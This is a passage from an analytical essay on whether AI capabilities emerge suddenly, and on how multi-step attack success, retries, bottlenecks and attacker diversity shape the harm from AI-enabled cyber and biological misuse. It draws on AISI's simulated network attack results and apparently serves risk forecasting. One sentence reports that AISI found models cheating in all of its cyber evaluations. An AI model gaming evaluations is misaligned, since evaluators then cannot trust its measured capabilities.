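Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved steadily rather than in jumps. When they kept the exact-match scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at about the rate that the product rule predicts. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent. One was exact match, and the other was the usual multiple-choice score. The multiple-choice score gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, so a tiny shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right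 one.

There are some good objections to this argument. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the errors are not really independent. Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also complain that some of the smooth curves are plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. I think this second complaint is partly beside the point, because the metric argument is compatible with a large rise in exact accuracy, as long as gradual improvement underlies it.

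Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They warned that exact matching could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence, and they found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving at model sizes where the scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and the product rule doesn't apply. The next step was therefore to score multiple-choice tests continuously and see whether the jump remained.

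### A bend that continuous scores do not remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots the scores of more than 30 models on 12 tests against each model's loss instead of its size. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and were all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models with a lot of training or large ones with less, so loss is a better horizontal axis than size.

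On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its predicted probabilities. Both still showed a change at about the same loss.

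This result is closer to Emanuel's hurricane curve, which has a threshold at 50 knots and very little damage just above it, than to a discontinuity, because the scores rise gradually once they start to move. Du and colleagues call it a tipping point, but nothing in the result suggests a process that feeds on itself or is hard to reverse. The evidence for a completely flat stretch before the bend is a bit weaker than the evidence for the bend itself, because the Brier score was already improving somewhat before the loss reached 2.2. They reply that a better Brier score does not always mean that a model has become better at the task.

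Some controlled experiments do show sharper changes. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred with model size. Both transitions also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them.

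### Training the same model again

Most graphs in this debate show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the network starts from random values and developers usually shuffle the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so a different seed can produce a different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks with hundreds of seeds at each size to see how much the seed matters.

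In one task, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, some networks did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain point, while the average result and the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually.

Training only one model of each size can mislead. Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. Someone who trains one of each has a 32% chance that only the large model learns the skill, which looks like an ability that emerges at that size. With the same odds, there is an 8% chance that all three models learn it, which looks like an ability that was there all along.

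The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so harsh scoring did not cause them. They also found one abrupt change. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers, but some three-layer networks did. The skill therefore required a minimum network size, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

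Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two small existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the final layers to random values 80 times, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, scored near zero. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, all versions scored at or above chance. Much of the split arose because the failing versions hadn't learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. This makes the result weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, although a model that can't give a usable answer is also of little use to a criminal.

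As with the levees, the average can change smoothly even when a single case changes in a step. A developer may train only one model at the largest size, so expected capability could rise smoothly with compute while the capability of the models that actually exist rises in jumps.

Studies of large populations of models find smoother curves. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly 7,000 model versions to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute described this boundary well on six benchmarks, and a more flexible curve predicted later models no better. The boundary barely moved between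 periods on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics, where the best later models reached higher scores with the same compute.

These results are reassuring about the field as a whole, but less so about any one model. Zhang and colleagues found that among models with no training beyond the initial stage, a larger model quite often scored lower than a smaller one. A boundary drawn through thousands of models does not show these reversals.

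### Suddenness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that claims of emergence combine two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. A change can have one without the other. A solar eclipse begins at a definite moment that astronomers can predict centuries ahead, whereas a share price can drift up and down gradually and still be unpredictable. For safety, a predictable jump may well be easier to handle than a gradual change that nobody can forecast.

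Scores on specific tests are often hard to predict even when they don't rise suddenly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance closely followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, in only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 fell into five groups, of which only one, breakthroughs, involves a sudden rise. In the other four, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

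The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores followed a straight line, not the share of abilities that improve smoothly, since a perfectly smooth S-curve would not count. All 46 tasks also come from one set of experiments, and the pattern can change with the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways. On BoolQ, a reading test, scores seemed to follow no trend because the models compared were too similar. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that a trend holds in each new setting before relying on it.

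When small models score zero, there is no trend to check. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) gets around this by making the test easier in small steps. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, another shows the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The hint level H is the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

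With enough help, even weak models score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the hint level. More help also has much the same effect as more compute. The researchers describe both with a single formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, σ is the logistic S-curve, L and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is the lowest possible score. Because C and H are inside the same brackets, a given amount of help has the same effect as a fixed increase in C. Researchers can therefore fit the curve to small models given hints, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without hints.

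They tested this on Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs, using the mathematics test GSM8K. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% without hints, while the largest scored 25.9%, so a plain graph would show a flat line and then a sharp rise. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the hinted forecast came within 3 percentage points of the largest model's score. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models with up to 10²² FLOPs.

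The 3-point result comes from the method that uses a stronger model. This method needs a suitable helper with the same token vocabulary. Across several model families and three tests, the two simpler methods together had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard approach. In one case, the standard forecast was close to 100% and the true score was 12%. The average of the two hinted forecasts was off by 3 points.

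Random seeds also affected the accuracy of this method. van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several training runs at most levels of compute. When they used only the original run at each level, the mean error of the method with the stronger model rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Few outsiders have access to repeated runs like these, and Delphi was the only model family in the study designed for this kind of comparison. The method also needs test questions with reliable worked solutions. The researchers suggest that it could extend to long tasks and safety tests, but they have not tested this.

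Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, shows more directly that a sudden change can be predictable. He studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text, which tends to appear abruptly during training. He trained 30 very small two-layer networks on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, and watched for a simpler component that forms first and lets the network use information from the previous token.

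Networks that formed this component earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Howe then applied his forecasting rule, unchanged, to new networks in two new settings. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 cases in one setting and in 9 of 10 in the other.

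The method can also give false alarms. In a language where looking back at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, the component formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. He had to combine the component with a behavioural sign to eliminate these false alarms. The component also appeared before induction in public models with at most about a billion parameters, but Howe says he has not established that the method works for frontier models. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which component to watch. Howe's result is best read as a proof that a sudden change can be forecast, at least for one well-understood ability in small networks.

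### A steady index and a benchmark that leapt

AI capabilities have improved over time without a single leap, though progress has been faster since April 2024. The research organization Epoch AI tracks this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and reached 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent pace at about 14 to 15 points a year.

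The pattern is very different on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, gives 0.50% as the best score by a leading model around the test's release in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is the fair comparison with earlier models, and the gap between the two shows that scores depend on the supporting software as well as the model.

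Both records can be accurate because a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Models below that range score near zero however much they improve, and models above it score near 100%, so the benchmark shows progress only while models are within the range. An index avoids this by adding harder tests as models approach the maximum score on the easier ones.

The three ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this account fairly well. If the score is treated as a share of successes, the odds (successes divided by failures) were about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in late July and 1.7 in early September. They grew by a factor of roughly two and a half to three a month in both periods, which is consistent with a steady climb along a logistic curve. At that pace, a score goes from 10% to 90% in about four months. Epoch's index would gain about 5 points in the same time, compared with the 41 points between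 GPT-4 and Astra. The three scores can be explained without a real jump, though they come from different models and can't rule one out.

An index of AI capabilities can rise steadily even if individual abilities appear suddenly. If a hundred abilities each appeared overnight, but on different dates, their average would still rise smoothly. The average therefore offers little reassurance to someone worried about one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen.

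### When the world gives no partial credit

A jump in measured skill that comes from all-or-nothing scoring is an artefact, because the model was improving the whole time and a better test would have shown it. But harm depends on what a model's output does in the world, where a partly correct output often achieves nothing. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the thief, malware that crashes on its first line steals nothing, and some network intrusions end at the first failed step.

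In such cases, pⁿ is the chance of success in the formula for expected harm. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at something that requires 20 steps, and AI raises their success rate at each step from 80% to 90%. The number of mistakes per attempt halves, which a test with partial credit would record as solid but unremarkable progress, but the number of successful crimes rises from about 12 to about 122. Where partial success also causes harm, as when a slightly more persuasive advertisement for a fake product wins slightly more buyers, harm follows the partial-credit score instead. An evaluator therefore needs a partial-credit score to see a change coming and, to estimate how much harm it will cause, a score that matches the way the harm happens.

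## How attacks with many steps make success rise steeply

Network intrusions and weapons projects usually take many steps. If an attacker needs all n of them and has a chance p of succeeding at each, the product rule gives an overall chance of P = pⁿ. P is very sensitive to small gains in p. A 1% increase in p, for example from 0.900 to 0.909, multiplies P by 1.01ⁿ. The gain in P is about n% for short chains (5.1% for 5 steps and 10.5% for 10), and compounding raises it to 37% for 32 steps. P is therefore a power law in p with exponent n, and a chain of only nine steps would match the exponent in Nordhaus's ninth-power estimate for hurricane damage.

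Success can rise steeply even if the steps aren't equally hard. If AI multiplies the chance of success at every step by 1.01, the overall chance grows by a factor that depends only on the number of steps. The steps don't have to be independent either, as long as each chance is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Anterola and colleagues define the chance of each phase of an attack this way, which makes the product exact. Measuring each step in a separate test and multiplying the averages can introduce errors. Attackers who get past the first step tend to be more skilled, or to have picked a weaker target, so they will probably do better than average at the second. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects this correlation between stages.

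The table covers a chain of 32 steps, as in the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use for their proposed threshold. It assumes that all steps are equally hard and every try is independent.

| Chance of success per step | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts | One attempt, with two tries at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 27% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% | 72% |
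| 95% | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

For a single attempt, halving the failure rate per step from 10% to 5% makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. Halving it from 2% to 1% raises the attack's chance of success only from 52% to 72%. That chance rises from 10% to 90% as the success rate per step goes from 93.1% to 99.7%, but this requires the failure rate per step to fall more than twentyfold.

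### Retries and alternative routes

An attacker who fails can often try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)^k

Ten attempts raise the chance of success from 3.4% to 29% for a chain whose steps each work 90% of the time. Retries also change the shape of the curve that relates overall success to the reliability of each step. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 10% to 90% as the success rate per step rises from 87% to 95%, which cuts the failure rate per step by less than a factor of three.

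Retries therefore make success rise faster with model size, which a longer chain alone does not. In the invented model family of the previous section, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes about 4.5 tenfold increases in size with a single attempt, but only about 1.5 with ten attempts. Retries also lower the model size at which an attack becomes dangerous.

The retry formula applies when the attacker wants only one success, such as access to one particular company. If criminals attack ten different companies and each success does its own damage, the expected number of successes is 10P, which has the same shape as P. The formula for expected harm already includes the number of attempts, so applying the retry formula as well would count them twice.

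Retrying individual steps raises an attacker's chance of success much more than retrying the whole chain. At 80% per step, two full attempts double the chance of success from 0.08% to 0.16%. Two tries at every step raise the chance of success to 96% for each step and 27% for the whole chain, because the attacker keeps earlier progress. Whether a failure sets the attacker back one step or the whole operation can therefore matter more than a large difference in skill.

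Retries help less in practice than the table suggests, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in one large dataset, repeated runs of the same model on the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. Failed attempts can also alert the defenders, who may then close the gap the attacker was trying to use.

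Attackers can sometimes choose between different routes to the same point. Anterola and colleagues use this structure for the first entry into a network, where either of two methods is enough:

chance of the step = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a and b are the chances that the first and second routes work. If they are 40% and 50%, the step succeeds 70% of the time. If AI doubles the first chance to 80% and leaves the second unchanged, the step succeeds 90% of the time. That is a relative gain of 29%, compared with 100% if the first route were the only one. Routes that already worked without AI therefore make success rise less steeply. They also reduce the chance that one very hard method blocks the entire attack.

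### Bottlenecks that AI does not help with

The bottleneck is the required step with the lowest chance of success. Suppose one step in a 32-step chain works 2% of the time, however good the AI is, while AI improves each of the other 31 from 90% to 99%. The overall chance of success rises from 0.08% to 1.5%, and perfect performance on those 31 steps would raise it only to 2%. The curve would look flat on a graph with a vertical axis from 0 to 100%, but for catastrophic harm, a nineteenfold increase in a small chance could be very serious.

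If a later model then raises the chance of completing the bottleneck step from 2% to 90%, the attack's overall chance of success jumps from 1.5% to 66%. Progress on the other steps had seemed nearly harmless, but it takes effect once the model gains this one skill. The jump is a true discontinuity only if the chance of completing the bottleneck step rises all at once. If it rises gradually, from 2% to 4% to 8%, the overall chance of success also doubles each time. An attacker may also get past the bottleneck without AI, for example by hiring someone who can do that step.

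*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) offers some evidence on bottlenecks in biology. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt virology-related laboratory tasks, either with help from AI models or with the internet only. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

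If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold on each of three required tasks separately, the product rule would predict 2.7 times as many completions. The trial found no increase. This could be because of a bottleneck that written advice can't remove, such as manual skill or time in the laboratory, or because of chance, since so few people in either group finished. The AI group did seem to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and a model that gives better practical guidance might help more with the steps where novices got stuck.

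### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The best public data on long chains comes from The Last Ones, the simulated attack in Anterola and colleagues' proposal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the simulated network, which has about 20 computers in four sections. The steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although an earlier estimate was 14.

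*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a research paper on this network and a smaller industrial one, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. Progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the budget. Spending more tokens requires no technical skill, so an attacker can complete more steps by paying more.

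With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. That model was the first to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 runs. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. When AISI first published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10 runs, but AISI's later post gives 3 in 10. The difference hardly matters, because 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

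By July, models were getting further through the attack. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt with 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. A hundred attempts with either model would cost less than $10,000, so money would do little to limit retries.

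A well-defended company would be a harder target than the simulated network, because no one defends the network during the test and the test does not penalise the model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against strong defences. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to treat a completion rate as a real-world success rate.

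AISI warns in *More compute, more capability* that limits on computing power affect both how difficult a task models can solve and how fast they appear to progress. AISI expects that Mythos Preview would improve further with more than 100 million tokens, so a better-funded attacker may already be further along the curve than results at that budget suggest.

### Do failures cluster at hard steps?

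The simplest model of such an attack gives every step the same chance p and ends the run at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

p + p² + … + p³²

For a model to complete 16 of the 32 steps on average, p must be about 0.953, which gives it a 22% chance of completing all 32. The table compares this prediction with the results for three models.

| Model | Average steps | Completions predicted in ten runs | Completions observed in ten runs |
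|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

Models seem to get stuck late in the chain more often than equal steps would imply. All three models finished less often than predicted, and if the steps were equal, the chance of four or fewer completions in the thirty runs would be about 2%. No single row is strong evidence against equal steps, because even with a true completion rate of 22%, all ten runs of Opus 4.6 would fail about 9% of the time.

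The spread of the runs is also evidence against the equal-steps model. Under that model, a third of Opus 4.6's runs should get past step 22, but the best run of any AI model in AISI's research paper stopped at step 22. If runs average 16 steps, the chance that none gets past step 22 is about 2% for ten runs and 13% for five, so the strength of this evidence depends a lot on how many runs had the full budget.

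The later steps also take longer. An expert would need about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the 22 steps completed in that best run, or 16 minutes per step. The remaining ten would take 8 hours, or 48 minutes per step, so the run completed about two thirds of the steps but less than half of the work.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, though it had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. A hard step could explain the stall, but AISI cautions that it is unclear from the graphs whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or has trouble sustaining a long plan. The steps are also only roughly sequential, and a model can keep trying at a difficult point while it has tokens left. This is another reason the equal-steps model, in which the first failure is final, is a simplification.

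The results for AISI's industrial network show how a bottleneck early in an attack can hide a model's ability to carry out later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Someone who knew only the first result might have concluded that industrial attacks were still far off.

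If hard steps cause most of the failures, the average number of steps completed is a poor predictor of how often a model finishes the whole attack. In a 32-step attack, ten runs that each complete 16 steps have the same average as five that complete none and five that complete all 32. The completion rate can stay at zero while the average rises, then increase quickly when a model gets past the last hard step.

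### Half-lives

Researchers have also studied this problem using task length, measured by the time a human needs, instead of the number of steps. The research organisation METR gives models tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, and reports each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

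S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. It follows from the product rule if a long task is a chain of equally long pieces, all of which must succeed. A model with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

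The formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it can do 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. A task that the model must complete 99% of the time would have to be about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon.

The half-life model can also be used to estimate how long the rise in success would take. For an attack of fixed length, the horizon has to grow about 22-fold for the chance of success to rise from 10% to 90%. For a 20-hour attack, it has to grow from 6 hours to 132 hours. AISI estimates from METR's data that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the transition would take about 19 months. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, it would take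 31 months. Either transition would be fairly gradual, but a developer that releases a major model once a year would cross most of it in one or two releases.

### Failure rates that change during a task

The constant rate has not held up well. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets the length of task the model can typically handle. The shape κ describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, while for humans it was about 0.37. Better models had longer horizons, but κ showed no clear relationship with capability.

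This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in February 2026. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that models do better on very long tasks than a half-life predicts and worse on very short ones. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a κ of 0.6 completes an 8-hour task 9% of the time, whereas a half-life of one hour would give 0.4%. It completes a 6-minute task 84% of the time instead of 93%. For a criminal who can tolerate many failures, the difference on long tasks matters more than the difference on short ones.

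The data don't show which curve is right when success rates are very high or very low. Hamilton's curve fitted seven models better, and the S-shaped curve that METR uses fitted seven better. The two curves agree closely for success rates between 20% and 80% but diverge outside that range. Ord notes that their estimates of the length of task a model can do 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton also points out that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

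More fundamentally, κ may not describe what happens during a task, because it also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model has a half-life of 1 hour on hard tasks and 10 hours on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average success rate falls by 28% as task length goes from zero to one hour, but by only 7% from nine hours to ten. The failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant in every task, because nearly all the successes at nine hours come from easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao shows mathematically that METR's curves cannot rule it out. The curves are also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

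Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Succeeding twice is harder than that if the rate falls during the task, and easier if it rises. In Zhao's main analyses, no model's results clearly pointed to a falling rate. In an older release of METR's data, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. The newer release was less clear. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

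These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't check, including that separate runs don't share a hidden cause of failure. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a human needs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give models the same task at several lengths.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to that experiment. Mittal tested nine models in more than 10,000 runs of artificial tasks, varying the number of steps. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a curve that assumes a constant chance of success at each step fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length, and then their success rate collapsed. Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in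 the last, and models rarely recovered from an error.

In the task that most resembled independent work, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links by looking up each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with sixteen. If the chance of success per step were constant, 87% at eight steps would imply 76% at sixteen. The models in the study were fairly small or old, and some of the smaller ones had erratic results, so the drop may not occur in current systems. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also hard to reconcile with the formula. They give 42% success for eight steps at an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%.

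Whether the failure rate rises or falls during an attack greatly affects how quickly danger could arrive. The next table shows how long it would take for the chance of success at an attack of fixed length to rise from 10% to 90% if time horizons kept doubling every 4.2 months. The value κ = 2 is only an illustration, and the ten attempts are independent tries at the same target.

| Failure rate during the attack | Growth in time horizon, one attempt | Time needed, one attempt | Time needed, ten attempts |
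|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (κ = 0.6) | 171-fold | 31 months | 11 months |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 22-fold | 19 months | 6 months |
| Rises (κ = 2) | 4.7-fold | 9 months | 3 months |

On AISI's simulated network, success rose faster than a constant failure rate and this pace of improvement would imply. The later version of Mythos Preview finished 60% of its runs by May 2026. A model on the same trend should have finished about 43% three months earlier, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs. At a 43% success rate, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Setting κ to 2 lowers the expected earlier rate to about 25%, but the chance of no completions is still only about 5%. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded its earlier trend on shorter cyber tasks, so faster improvement probably explains part of the gap. The rest could be due to a few hard steps that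 models became able to complete between February and May.

Which row of the table applies depends on what is being predicted. For one kind of attack on one kind of target, the relevant failure rate is the one within that attack, which may well be constant or rising. For a large mixture of easy and hard attacks, the pooled curve with κ below 1 is more appropriate, and success rises more slowly because different attacks become feasible at different times.

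## How differences among attackers and targets smooth the total

The level of AI capability that makes an attack feasible depends on both the attack and the attacker. An experienced criminal may need only a little help to break into a company, while a beginner needs a system that does nearly all the work. Because these levels differ, total harm can rise gradually with capability even if the harm from each attacker starts abruptly.

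### Adding up individual thresholds

Suppose attacker i does no harm until AI capability reaches a threshold λᵢ, and from then on does hᵢ units of harm a year. The total harm at capability c is the sum of hᵢ over every attacker whose threshold is c or lower. If there are N attackers and each does the same harm h, the total is

D(c) = N · h · F(c)

where F(c) is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, meaning the share of attackers whose threshold is c or lower. The slope at any point depends on how many attackers have thresholds close to it. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, the total is an S-curve with a transition width of 2.56 standard deviations, so the more the attackers differ, the gentler the rise.

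Differences among targets add to the spread. In a simple model, an attack works once the AI's capability plus the attacker's own skill exceeds the target's defences. If skill has a standard deviation of 6 points and defences independently have one of 8, the capability threshold has a standard deviation of 10 across attacker-target pairs (the square root of 6² + 8²), and the transition is about 26 points wide. If all targets had the same defences, the width would shrink to about 15 points.

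Storm and flood losses add up in the same way. A gust that strips the roof from one house may leave the house next door untouched, but losses across a region climb steadily with wind speed. Prahl and colleagues use one formula for storms, coastal floods and the heatwave deaths mentioned earlier, and say it applies generally to "granular portfolios", or collections of many separate items. In their two case studies, the largest source of uncertainty was the strength of the storm or flood. For AI, it could easily be capability, which is much harder to measure than wind speed.

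Engineers often build the regional total from separate curves. *Vulnerability Modeling for the Adaptation of Physical Systems to Climate Change Extremes* (2026) describes damage curves for single assets that can be combined to cover a group. Hazus, the US government's disaster-loss software, has different curves for different types of building, according to *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction* (2025). A model of AI misuse can similarly use a separate curve for each type of attacker.

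Attackers who use AI seem to vary a lot. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and found 482 attack techniques among them. It also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, but these scores can't be used to draw F(c) because they measure how dangerous each user was rather than how capable an AI system the user needed.

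### A thousand small attackers and ten powerful ones

The total can be less smooth than one would expect from the number of attackers. In an invented example, a thousand attackers do 1 unit of harm each, and their thresholds have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Another ten attackers are more powerful and do 100 units each, and their thresholds have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of only 2. Each group can do 1,000 units of harm.

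| Capability | Expected harm from the thousand | Expected harm from the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 159 | 0 | 159 |
| 50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 60 | 841 | 0 | 841 |
| 66 | 945 | 23 | 968 |
| 70 | 977 | 500 | 1,477 |
| 74 | 992 | 977 | 1,969 |
| 80 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

Total harm grows by about 21 units per point of capability between 60 and 66, then doubles between 66 and 74, growing by about 125 units per point. Almost all of the second increase is due to 1% of the attackers. Someone who had watched harm rise as capability went from 40 to 66 would reasonably have expected it to level off near 1,000.

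The rise is steep because the ten each do a lot of harm and have similar thresholds. If their thresholds had a standard deviation of 10, like those of the larger group, the curve at 70 would climb by about 45 units per point instead of 205. If they each did only 1 unit of harm, they would add 10 units altogether, which would barely change the total.

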